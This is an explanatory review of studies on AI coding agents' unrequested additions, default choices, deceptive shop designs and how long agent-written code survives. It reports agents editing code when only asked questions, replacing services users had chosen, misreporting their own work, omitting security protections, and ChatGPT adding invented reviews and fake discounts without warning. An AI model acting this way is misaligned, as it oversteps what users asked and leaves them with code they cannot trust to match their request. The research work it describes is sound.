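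The models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen, which is over-editing rather than a default choice. Zhang and colleagues counted 11,582 such swaps in 571,057 responses (about 2%) to prompts that included working or broken code. One of the researchers had run into the problem when they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used the open-source tool Dragonfly and got back one that used Google's paid speech service.

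In a user test, 87% of participants failed to notice a swapped service and accepted the code. Figures on acceptance are rare, but this one comes from a test situation and covers replacements of services users had named, not choices the request left open. On a set of prompts with many known swaps, naming the service to keep cut the swap rate from an average of 30% to 10%. Asking the model to be fair and objective raised the swap rate for all seven models.

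### Security settings nobody mentioned

When a request doesn't mention security, the model decides which protections to include. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), Ong and Vikati had each agent build the same web application six times, three times with each of two frameworks (ready-made bases for applications). The prompts described logins, file uploads, search and administration in detail but left many security settings unspecified. They then ran 33 tests on every application, 25 for stated requirements and 8 for protections that nobody had requested.

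All 12 applications blocked attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder, and none revealed which email addresses had accounts. But none limited repeated login attempts, and none sent the three protective browser headers that the tests looked for. Only three rejected a very weak password.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, built six login systems without a limit on password guesses. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the same model had written 60 new lines in response to a one-line bug. So a model that tends to add checks can still leave out ones the program needs. A missing limit is also harder for a user to correct than a needless check, because only the check appears in the diff.

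Claude Code always installed the bcrypt library to protect stored passwords, while Codex always used the programming language's built-in functions. Ong and Vikati consider both acceptable. The framework mattered more than the agent. On the stated requirements, both agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests with FastAPI and 73% to 75% with Next.js. About half of the gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically, because when a model leaves a setting alone, the user gets the default that the framework's developers chose.

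With only 12 sessions, the percentages could easily shift, but other tests have found similar gaps. At AppSec Day Israel (2026), researchers presented a test in which five agents each built three applications from prompts without security guidance. People and tools together found 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* lists missing limits on login attempts and insecure login tokens among the flaws that recurred across several agents. Users may not fill these gaps, since Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that people in the ChatGPT conversations rarely asked about code security.

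### Web pages from a mood

People who can't program often describe a website by its feel, such as playful and appealing to children. The model has to turn that into a layout, a colour palette, fonts and text. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 papers, articles and posts about building websites this way and tried six popular tools. Most of the tools built a complete site at once. Only Replit asked for more detail when the prompt was too short.

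In one example, models gave a website for Japan a sparse, minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese cultural preference. But Japanese websites are often dense with information. A user from elsewhere could easily believe the mistaken explanation and keep the layout because of it.

Shin and colleagues argue that choices like these will make websites more alike, particularly if creators accept the first version because it already looks finished. They identify where this could happen but don't measure how similar generated sites are, or whether they are more similar than sites built from the templates people used before.

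### Whether model defaults become industry defaults

Ong and Vikati make a much larger claim about Claude Code, that "the stacks it chooses become the stacks" (a stack is the set of tools a program is built on). This is true only if agents write enough software to matter, users keep what the agents pick, and tools gain users because agents pick them. The last condition is the hardest to establish because models learn from existing code, so popular tools tend to appear in their answers whether or not those answers make the tools more popular.

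Agents certainly write enough software. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026.

Evidence on the second condition is thinner, and it partly contradicts the claim. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 pull requests that agents had written for fairly popular projects and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. In an established project, somebody has usually chosen the libraries already, so the agent has little left to decide. Reviewers merged pull requests that added dependencies somewhat less often. In Python and C#, which account for most of these cases, the merge rate was about 11 percentage points below the average for the language. Reviewers accept or reject a pull request as a whole, though, so they may have objected to something other than the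 library.

Agents imported 3,988 different external libraries across all the pull requests, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow preferences in laboratory tests. The contrast is weaker than it looks because more than 1,800 projects with different purposes will need many different libraries, even if an agent always picks the same one for each job. There is also no matching count for human developers. Defaults should have the most influence in new projects, where most choices are still open and where Amplifying ran its tests. Twist and Zhang included only projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so they would have missed most new ones.

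*ADK Arena* (2026) compiles downloads, stars and counts of dependent projects for 51 frameworks used to build AI agents, and finds that five of them receive over 93% of the downloads. But these totals don't separate tools that people chose from tools that agents chose. The concentration alone doesn't show that agents influenced adoption, since success in open-source software was already very uneven, as *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) points out. One plausible mechanism is that models write better code for some libraries than for their rivals, which could push users towards those libraries. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) measures the difference in quality but only infers its effect on users.

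The best evidence that models affect public code concerns style. *code_transformed* (2025) reports large-scale signs of their influence on programming style in GitHub projects, though it can't determine what share of developers used them. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compares projects by creation date and finds that variable and function names have become more alike in recent ones, most clearly in Python. The strongest declines in variety coincide with the spread of AI tools, but the timing differs between languages, and the comparison can't rule out other causes, such as automatic style checkers or shared templates.

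A more direct test would compare the tools used in new projects that contain traces of different agents. In early 2026, Claude Code picked Bun far more often than Codex did. If defaults drive adoption, new JavaScript projects with traces of Claude Code should use Bun more often than similar projects with traces of Codex, and should still use it months later. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Even a clear difference might not be due to defaults, because developers who already like Bun may also prefer Claude Code. Changes between model versions would be more informative, because an update can change the default for existing users while the group of users stays largely the same. Amplifying found that the most frequent pick changed in six categories between the February models and Fable 5.

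## What developers accept, correct and discard while they work

Benchmarks and tool surveys don't cover what users decide to keep once the model has finished writing. Kumar and colleagues came closer to observing that decision. Their 19 developers each spent about an hour using the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work on open issues in projects they already knew. They worked on 33 issues in all. The researchers used the recordings to classify the 269 prompts, the agent's actions in response and the participants' reactions.

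Half of the prompts asked for a code change, and most of the others asked how something worked or asked for a test run. The agent also changed code after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for a change. Participants rejected changes 10% of the time when the agent had changed code. They watched the agent live during 95% of the responses that contained code changes and reviewed the diff after 67%. Some read the agent's explanation instead, but after about a quarter of these responses they checked neither the diff nor the explanation.

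### Why 38% and 10% don't give a retention rate

The 10% covers all code changes, most of which users requested, so the share of unrequested changes they keep may not be 90%.

The two figures together don't show how often participants rejected unsolicited changes, because Kumar and colleagues don't break the rejections down. About 135 prompts asked for no code change, and 38% of those, or about 50, led to one anyway. If nearly all the other prompts also led to code changes, there were about 185 responses with changes, and participants rejected something after 18 or 19 of them. Participants rejected over a third of what they hadn't asked for if all those rejections concerned unsolicited changes, but almost none of it if only one or two did.

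The 38% also leaves out many unrequested additions. It covers cases where an agent treats a question as a request for an edit. If someone asks for a CSV button and the agent also adds a date filter, the figure would not include the filter, because the user had asked for code.

A participant who didn't reject a change did not necessarily keep it. In 52% of the prompts that sought code changes, participants asked the agent to refine something it had already written. They wrote code by hand on 14 of the issues, and on 10 of those they only edited the agent's suggestions. Someone who dislikes the retry logic in a diff can accept the whole diff and then tell the agent to take the retries out, which wouldn't count as a rejection here. The sessions also ended before anyone submitted a pull request, so there is no final version to calculate retention from.

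Participants were warier when the agent did a lot at once. They stopped it early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as edits or terminal commands, and in 9% of shorter ones. One participant who failed to finish an issue complained, "I had to force delete things and it created a mess."

Kumar and colleagues advise against generalising from numbers this small. They had also told participants to use the agent for everything and make only small changes by hand, after some people in the pilot sessions gave up on it and edited manually. Developers doing their normal work would probably have abandoned the agent's work more often. Most participants had never used Cursor before, and the model in the study is far behind current ones.

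### From single suggestions to whole tasks

A rejection rate of 10% looks very low next to older figures for autocomplete. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which developers rejected about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions.

This doesn't mean that developers have become less choosy. Autocomplete offers grey text at the cursor whether or not the programmer wants help. The programmer accepts it with one keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type, perhaps without reading it. An agent changes code in response to a prompt that somebody took the trouble to write. If it makes ten edits and the user likes eight, correcting the other two makes more sense than rejecting all ten.

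Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions across 66,329 interactions with an autocomplete tool inside a large technology company. Neither the length of a suggestion nor its similarity to the code before it made a meaningful difference. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous seven days, and the same was true of projects.

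Jiang and colleagues could predict the decision with 92% accuracy from twelve features of this kind, on a sample balanced between acceptances and rejections. None of the features describes the suggestion itself. Acceptance may be partly a habit, or the tool may suit some people's work better than others', so that those people are right to keep accepting. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the logs don't record how well the suggestion matched what the developer had in mind.

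In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen and colleagues compared the older style of assistance with an agent. They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with the agent OpenHands on tasks of the same type, such as fixing a bug in a large public project. Participants solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot.

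Despite this, participants tended to prefer Copilot for future work. Many said the agent did more than necessary. One wrote to it, "I did not expect 10 files to be created", and each file had over 1,000 lines. Another had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Of the 20 participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

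With Copilot, participants always checked the work by running the code themselves, but with OpenHands they tended to ask the agent to run it and explain what it had changed. This saves time, and the explanation may well mention an extra file, but the user depends on the agent to include it. Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the excess the students removed.

### How much agent code reaches a commit

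The best source on what developers keep in ordinary work is SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of almost 18,000 recorded sessions. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves the conversation with the agent and links it to the resulting commit. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agent had made and labelled each line by origin, then checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit.

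This gives two measures of retention. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines for the CSV export, replaces 10 of them itself, and leaves 90 for the user, who commits 60. Coding efficiency is the share of all the lines written that the user commits, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The code survival rate is the share of the lines left for the user that the user commits, 60 out of 90, or 67%. The actual averages are 59.4% and 65.4%.

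Users left out about 30% of all the lines the agents wrote, and the agents overwrote about 8% themselves. Users rewrote by hand most of the few other lines that weren't kept. The agents' rewrites also reflect what users wanted, since agents typically rewrite code after a user objects and asks for a different version.

Several features of the sample push these averages up. The averages exclude the quarter of sessions in which humans wrote all the committed code, along with any agent code that users threw away in those sessions. If a user abandons the agent's work completely, the session never reaches the dataset. Baumann and colleagues could also match only 47.7% of sessions cleanly to a commit. A line that the user moves to another file or rewrites counts as lost even if the idea survives, which pushes the averages down, but this seems to matter less. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 had left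 no trace in the commit.

In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, coding efficiency was only 44.3%, and Tang and colleagues, for example, cite this lower figure. By September, SWE-chat had grown from 205 projects to 707, the number of sessions had more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions had dropped from 85% to 69%. Baumann and colleagues list these changes but don't say what raised the efficiency figure.

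The spread of vibe coding, defined as sessions where the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, may explain part of the rise in how much agent code users keep. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, and users keep more of the agent's code in these sessions. But at the September rates, even a complete switch from shared writing to vibe coding would raise the average share kept only from 55.9% to 65.0%. The actual rise was 15 points and started from a much lower level, so better models, different agents or different users must also have contributed, unless the way of counting changed. The rise therefore doesn't show that any particular developer has become more willing to keep what an agent writes.

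### Whether users keep more because they look less

The higher retention in vibe coding may reflect less scrutiny, as Baumann and colleagues warn, and some of their other measurements bear on this:

| | Human and agent both wrote committed code | Agent wrote over 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all agent lines committed | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Share of the agent's final lines committed | 62.6% | 69.9% |
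| New security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The security findings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns. Vibe coding sessions had three times as many findings per line as the other sessions, which one would not expect if users kept more of the code because it was better. But this is weak evidence about how closely users checked the code. The two groups of sessions may involve different kinds of project, and an agent that writes nearly everything has more opportunities to introduce flaws, however carefully someone reads the result. A single rule about how projects refer to outside build tools also accounts for a third of all findings.

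Pushback seems at first to support the opposite view. In the Claude Code sessions, the only ones for which Baumann and colleagues report pushback, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in 4.5%. The pushback rate was roughly the same in vibe coding as in other sessions, so people who let the agent write everything weren't simply accepting whatever it produced.

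But a user can push back without having read any code. Someone who sees a date filter they don't want will complain about it, while the retry logic has no visible effect until an export fails. Among the 20 topics that Baumann and colleagues identified, work on user interfaces had one of the two highest pushback rates, at 74%. This fits the idea that people object to what they can see, although interfaces are also a matter of taste and tend to need several attempts. Users could therefore push back just as often while reading much less of the diff.

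The pushback rate also includes users who changed their minds, as in "actually, let's do X instead", so it isn't an error rate. A small language model assigned the labels. In a test on 100 prompts, its labels matched those of human annotators 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all.

Users also reject some additions before the agent writes them. Claude Code can present a plan and wait before it edits anything. The step that ends the planning makes up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. If a user reads "add a date filter" in the plan and stops the agent there, the agent never writes the filter, so this rejection can't lower either measure of retention.

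### What users object to

In 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. They classified 10.2% of these episodes (about 1,640, or 8 per 100 sessions) as self-initiated overreach, meaning that the agent went beyond the request. More often, the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38% of episodes), misread what the developer wanted (27%), or misreported its own work (23%). An episode could have more than one label.

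Two kinds of overreach recurred. In one, which Kumar and colleagues had counted, the agent treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to edit. In the other, it expanded a narrow task by adding infrastructure or changing the architecture. Both seem to be partly due to misunderstanding, since 39% of the overreach episodes also involved a misread request.

The label doesn't cover every addition that developers complained about. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. This case falls under broken instructions because the developer had said the change should be small. A count of all objections to excess work would therefore be higher than 10.2%, but nobody has published one.

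Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes involving overreach fell, while the share involving broken instructions rose. There were also fewer episodes per user message, so visible complaints about overreach became rarer per message as well as relative to other complaints. The fall in overreach's share was clear for agents inside code editors but not statistically significant for agents that run in a terminal, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

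The fall could be due to better models, or to users who had stopped checking or had come to expect extras and no longer mentioned them. Tang and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they count only complaints made in the chat, so a developer who silently deletes the date filter looks the same in their data as one who gladly keeps it.

The study is also not fully independent of SWE-chat, because more than a quarter of its sessions (5,785) come from the first release of that dataset. Both groups of developers had chosen to publish their conversations with an agent, which most people don't do.

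### Web shops with invented reviews

When a log shows no reaction from a user, the reason could be almost anything, but an experimenter can ask people directly what they think of the assistant's output. Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) did this in *Create a Fear of Missing Out* with 20 people who had some programming experience. Each participant used ChatGPT to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop, either a product catalogue or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. The participants then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page's results, in neutral terms such as "we need to get more people to buy our product".

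Krauß and colleagues searched the pages for deceptive designs, which are design tricks that push visitors towards choices they might not otherwise make. Only six of the 20 first versions contained any, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. Invented discounts were the most common, and other pages had made-up customer reviews, offers that were about to expire or a newsletter box that was already ticked. The count includes milder techniques, such as showing the shop's own shoe larger than competitors' shoes.

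Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. Two were dissatisfied because the design looked dated or parts of it didn't work. Four participants objected to the manipulation, but only when Krauß and colleagues asked directly about the morality of the design. Two objected to the fake reviews, one to flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline, and one to needless urgency.

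The other 16 may still have noticed something. One said that his page "invents fake reviews" and still rated its morality positively. Another was very satisfied because he didn't think anyone could "manipulate the customers further". ChatGPT had also been fairly open about its methods and told one participant that it was using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". But it almost never warned that anything might be wrong with them. Krauß and colleagues found one caution in all the conversations, about the ticked box. So some participants approved of what they had seen, and others may never have thought about it, but the answers don't show how many were in each group.

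We also can't tell from the study how many people would keep such a design. The rules forbade participants to edit the code by hand. Krauß and colleagues also excluded anyone whose prompts named specific elements or operations, because they wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions. They would have excluded a participant who wrote "remove the fake reviews". Participants also had less reason to worry about the design because no real customer stood to lose money.

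The invented reviews are also less clearly an unrequested addition than the date filter. Participants had asked for more sales without specifying a method, so the assistant had to choose one. Most people would still not expect that request to produce testimonials from customers who don't exist.

In *Deception at Scale*, a larger study by a different team, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models generate 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels, shopping carts and cancellation pages. One third of the prompts stressed business goals, one third stressed users' interests, and one third mentioned neither. Four interaction designers inspected every result and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. Compared with the neutral prompts, stressing business goals raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points, and stressing users' interests lowered it by 5.8. These figures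 imply a rate of a little over half for the neutral prompts.

The models therefore produced deceptive designs even when nobody had mentioned sales, although the definition was broad. It covered a sign-up form that didn't explain what would happen to the customer's email address, and a cart with no way to remove an item. In a follow-up experiment with 216 components, a prompt built around human values reduced deceptive designs more than an explicit instruction to avoid them did.

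No developer in *Deception at Scale* had to decide whether to keep any of this. In a real shop, the cart would probably not last long, because the first customer who put the wrong shoes in it would complain. An invented review causes the shop's owner no such trouble, and customers can't easily tell it is fake.

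## How long merged code stays, and what that shows

If nobody complains about the invented reviews, they could stay in the shop's code for years. Git records every change to a file, so researchers can measure how long code lasts after a merge. Three research teams have compared how long agents' code and human code last in public projects. Their figures cover all the code, whether or not anyone requested it.

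### How survival analysis works

Studies usually measure a line's survival from when its pull request merges until a later commit changes or deletes the line. Many lines are still unmodified when the study ends, so their full lifetime is unknown. Statisticians call these lines censored. Counting them as permanent would overstate survival, and leaving them out would understate it.

A survival curve shows the estimated share of lines that are still unmodified t days after the merge. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, multiplies one factor for every day on which something changed:

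```
S(t) = (1 − d1/n1) × (1 − d2/n2) × ...
```

Here d is the number of lines that changed that day, and n is the number that were unmodified and still under observation just before it.

Suppose researchers follow ten lines of code. Two of them change on day 20, so the curve drops to 8/10, or 80%. Four others came from a later pull request and are only 60 days old when the study ends, which leaves four lines under observation after that age. One of those changes on day 90, and the curve drops to 0.80 × 3/4, or 60%. Counting all seven lines with no observed change as surviving would give 70%.

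The hazard is the chance that a so far unmodified line changes on a given day, and a hazard ratio divides one group's hazard by another's. If 2 in 1,000 unmodified human lines change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means 1.66 in 1,000 unmodified agent lines do. At these rates, 70% of the human lines and 74% of the agent lines would be unmodified after 180 days. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer, but a 17% lower hazard can mean a difference of only four percentage points in the share of lines still unmodified.

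### Lines from 215 projects

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the suspicion that agents write "disposable" code, which people merge quickly and soon replace. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months in which somebody could change it. They compared agent lines only with human lines in the same project, because some projects rewrite their code far more often than others.

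A few huge pull requests contributed many of the lines. When Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request the same weight, the hazard ratio for changes to agent lines, relative to human lines, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed. The rates of change did not differ in the first two weeks, but after day 90 the hazard ratio was 0.65.

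The effect came from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The ratio for this group, which also includes Cursor and Claude Code, was 0.76. The ratio for Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks, was 0.95, not significantly different from human code.

The evidence that agent code is not disposable is stronger than the evidence that it outlasts human code. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, the overall ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. The supervised agents' pull requests also merged later in the year than the human ones. In a comparison within the same project and month, the supervised agents' ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24, but few project-months contained both kinds of code.

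### Eighty-eight ways to analyse the same lines

Later that year, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed the same pull requests, varying nine measurement choices, including how to recognise a line that has moved, whether reformatting counts as a modification, and how long to track the code. It combined the main choices that affect survival into 88 analyses, half for the supervised agents and half for Devin.

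For the supervised agents, 24 analyses found that agent code lasted significantly longer than human code, 19 found no significant difference, and one found that it changed sooner. In 42 of the 44 analyses, the estimated ratio was below 1, meaning agent code lasted longer. Copilot accounted for most of the effect. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but all 44 analyses use the same code, so they aren't independent confirmations.

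For Devin, one analysis found longer survival, 40 found no significant difference, and three found earlier changes. These results depend on how one calculates the uncertainty. A single commit can change hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines provide much less information than hundreds of unrelated ones. Of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects, 15 found that Devin's code was modified sooner when they treated lines as independent. Only three did when they accounted for the connection between lines in the same project, which is no more than chance would produce.

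One pull request shows how much a single choice can matter. Devin added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme in one go, which was 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data, and only 4.8% of them changed later. These are Devin's hazard ratios across all projects:

| What counts equally | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Every line, without the pdfme pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
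| Every pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of consecutive added lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

Devin's code lasts slightly longer than human code overall, but changes about 40% faster if one pull request is left out. Neither difference is statistically significant. Blocks of code are probably the most useful unit for studying unrequested additions, because a date filter is one addition whether it takes 20 lines or 200. The result for blocks is statistically significant, but it mixes differences between agents with differences between projects. When Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same projects, they found no significant difference for Devin in any of their 22 analyses. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so these analyses could have reliably detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

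### Two studies that seem to disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference either, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. Yet 75.8% of the agent lines survived, compared with 65.6% of the human lines. These raw shares don't account for differences between projects or for the age of the lines. The agent lines tended to be newer, so people had less time to change them.

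This result is compatible with the 0.91 that Rahman and colleagues found when they counted every line equally. The researchers disagree more clearly about why people change agent code. Xia and Miller found that the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agent lines than for human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified corrective commits. Keyword rules gave a ratio of 0.68 and language models gave 1.37, and neither was significant. This doesn't refute the 49%, since Xia and Miller had more recent data and their labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100 commits. But it's a reason to check the figure on a second data set before relying on it.

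In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents and the same number from people, and checked whether all the added lines were still there after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits stayed fully intact more often than any agent's, though the differences were small.

Counting a commit as intact only if none of its lines change puts large commits at a disadvantage. The median pull request in the sample changed 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people. If every line independently had a 0.2% chance of changing, 89% of 60-line commits would stay intact but only 47% of 376-line commits. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's pull requests were about as small as people's and its commits still stayed intact less often. The measurement also starts at an early commit,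 usually the first in the pull request, so it may include corrections reviewers requested before the merge.

Rahman and colleagues also used a version of this design, measuring the share of individual lines that were unmodified after three weeks. That share was lower for Claude Code (81.8%) and Devin (88.6%) than for people (91.7%), but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). Within the same projects, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer.

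Most merged lines stay for months, whoever wrote them. In the re-analysis, about 20% of the supervised agents' lines, 22% of Devin's and 25% of people's changed before the end of 2025. If unrequested additions last as long as other code, a merged one will probably still be there five months later. However, all this code predates August 2025, so the agents' lines come from much older models than people use now.

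### Why a line can last without anyone wanting it

A line may last because it works and people are happy with it, or because of where it is. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict at the merge which files touched by an agent would change later. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the words in the code scored 0.70, while those based on the file's size and number of recent changes scored 0.78. The retry logic from the CSV example would probably last longer in a file that nobody works on than in a busy one, even if people disliked it equally in both.

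Tests, a common kind of elaboration, raise the same problem. Lines in test files lasted longer than other lines, and 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24.1% of people's. Some of those tests are surely useful, but others may last because developers rarely have a reason to open a test that passes.

It's also possible that nobody read the line. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median Codex pull request merged half a minute after it opened, compared with 24 minutes for pull requests written by people. Nobody can review much code in half a minute, although the developers may have read it in Codex before opening the pull request. A flaw in unread code can go unnoticed until something triggers it.

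Unread code doesn't always last, though. Xia and Miller found that agent lines changed faster, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review. The difference was about 6% for every ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. The association is weak, and together all the project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

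Finally, people may keep code because they are afraid to remove it. A colleague who finds the retry logic a year later can't easily tell whether an agent added it unasked or a developer wanted it after a real failure. Leaving it in takes no work that day, and removing it could break the export. This could plausibly explain why unwanted code lasts, but none of the three teams measured how often people keep code for this reason.

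A change to a line doesn't mean that somebody rejected it. In one project, a single commit was the first to touch 128 of the lines Devin wrote, and in 111 of them it changed only names, values or formatting. Across all the code in the re-analysis, 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only spacing.

Sometimes an agent changes or deletes the merged code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes and deletions that ended the survival of agent-written lines. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code, and the agents' share was also low when measured in lines. Differences in the period studied or the choice of projects may explain the gap. Either way, a date filter can disappear because an agent rewrote the page, without anyone deciding to remove it.

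### How to label unrequested lines

None of these studies separates requested from unrequested code. To do that, researchers would need the original request, which is often missing from public projects. In the sample from Popescu and colleagues, about half of Copilot's pull requests linked to an issue describing the task, but Codex's and Devin's rarely did. The SWE-chat recordings would be a better place to start because they connect conversations with commits.

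Annotators would then have to read the request, any later messages and the project as it was before the change. They would label each block of added or edited code as required by the request, a default choice, an elaboration, an unrequested feature or an out-of-scope edit. They would also need a label for unclear cases, such as greying out the export button while the table is empty. Two people should label a sample independently, without knowing which blocks survived. If the user later asked for the date filter or said they liked it, the annotators should record that.

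Language models could probably do much of the sorting. In the re-analysis, three models classified 5,303 commits by purpose for about $47, and their labels agreed with human labels roughly as well as two people's labels agreed with each other. Deciding whether a request required a piece of code is a different task, so researchers would have to check the models' labels on it separately.

With these labels, researchers could compare requested and unrequested blocks from the same pull request, which would share an agent, project and merge date. They would still have to account for how often each file is edited, since unrequested blocks may end up in files that change less. They would also need to label whether a person removed what a block did, an agent replaced it, or someone only reformatted it.

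If people deliberately removed unrequested blocks much more often than requested ones, many of the unrequested blocks were probably unwanted. If both kinds survived equally often, the result would be harder to interpret, because people can only remove what they have noticed, and finding out whether they had noticed would take an experiment. The method would also miss default choices that leave something out. For example, when a login page doesn't limit password guesses, there is no line of code to label.

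## What research on defaults predicts

A project's history can't show whether people kept something because they wanted it or because they did nothing. Experimenters can come closer to an answer by changing what people get if they do nothing. Economists and psychologists have studied the default effect for pensions, organ donation, insurance and shopping. They measured how many people ended up with a pension plan or a light bulb, not how much code people kept, so their results can suggest what to look for in programming but not how large the effect will be.

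### What people would choose if asked

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in an online experiment to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Among people who would be donors unless they declined, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% of those who had to sign up. A third group had no default and had to choose an answer, which is called active choice. In that group, 79% agreed (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021, *The Limits of Defaults*).

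The rate of agreeing to be a donor differed by 40 percentage points between the two defaults. People who were donors by default agreed about as often as people who had to choose. Nearly all of the gap came from people who were non-donors by default, many of whom would have said yes if asked but never signed up.

Suppose that 82% of the users who get the date filter with their CSV button keep it. Adding the filter by default made almost no difference if 79% would have said yes when asked, but a big difference if only 40% would have. Researchers could measure this by having other users answer yes or no before the agent writes the filter. Counting how many users request a date filter when they don't get one wouldn't be enough, because most of them would never have thought of it, whereas everybody in the donation experiment at least read the question.

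Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Earlier employees had to sign up. Among employees who had worked there for three to 15 months, 86% of those enrolled automatically took part, compared with 37% of those hired the year before. Neither group had to make an active choice, so much of this gap could consist of people who had meant to save but never signed up.

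Automatically enrolled employees saved 3% of their pay unless they changed the rate, and 76% of those in the plan saved exactly 3%. Among participants hired earlier, only about 10% had chosen 3%, and the most common choice was 6%.

Many of the people at the 3% default would otherwise have saved nothing. To allow for this, Madrian and Shea assumed that everyone whom automatic enrolment had drawn into the plan stayed at 3%. With the few who would have picked 3% anyway, that would put 53% of the new employees at this rate, but the actual share was 65%. So the default apparently also led about 12% of the new employees, who would have saved anyway, to save at 3% instead of a rate they would have chosen themselves.

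The retry limit in the CSV export could work the same way. The agent set it to three attempts. A developer who would have entered two or five if asked for a number may well leave it at three. If so, programs written with the same model should cluster at that model's number, and the cluster should shrink when developers have to enter a number themselves.

### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each set compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Here d is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

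To turn this into percentages, imagine that people's inclination towards an option follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain threshold takes it. If the default raises everybody's inclination by 0.68 standard deviations, then

```
share with default = Φ( Φ⁻¹(share without default) + 0.68 )
```

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into the share of people below it. A share of 50% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 27%, and 90% becomes about 98%. This is only a rough illustration, because Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d differently for yes-or-no decisions. But in the 38 sets of results with such decisions, the average difference was 27 percentage points, so the illustration isn't far off.

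Making an option the default can't increase its use much if nearly everyone would choose it anyway. If developers almost always want quotation marks around cells with commas, a high retention rate for those marks isn't evidence of a default effect. The effect could be larger for the date filter, because developers probably disagree about whether they want it.

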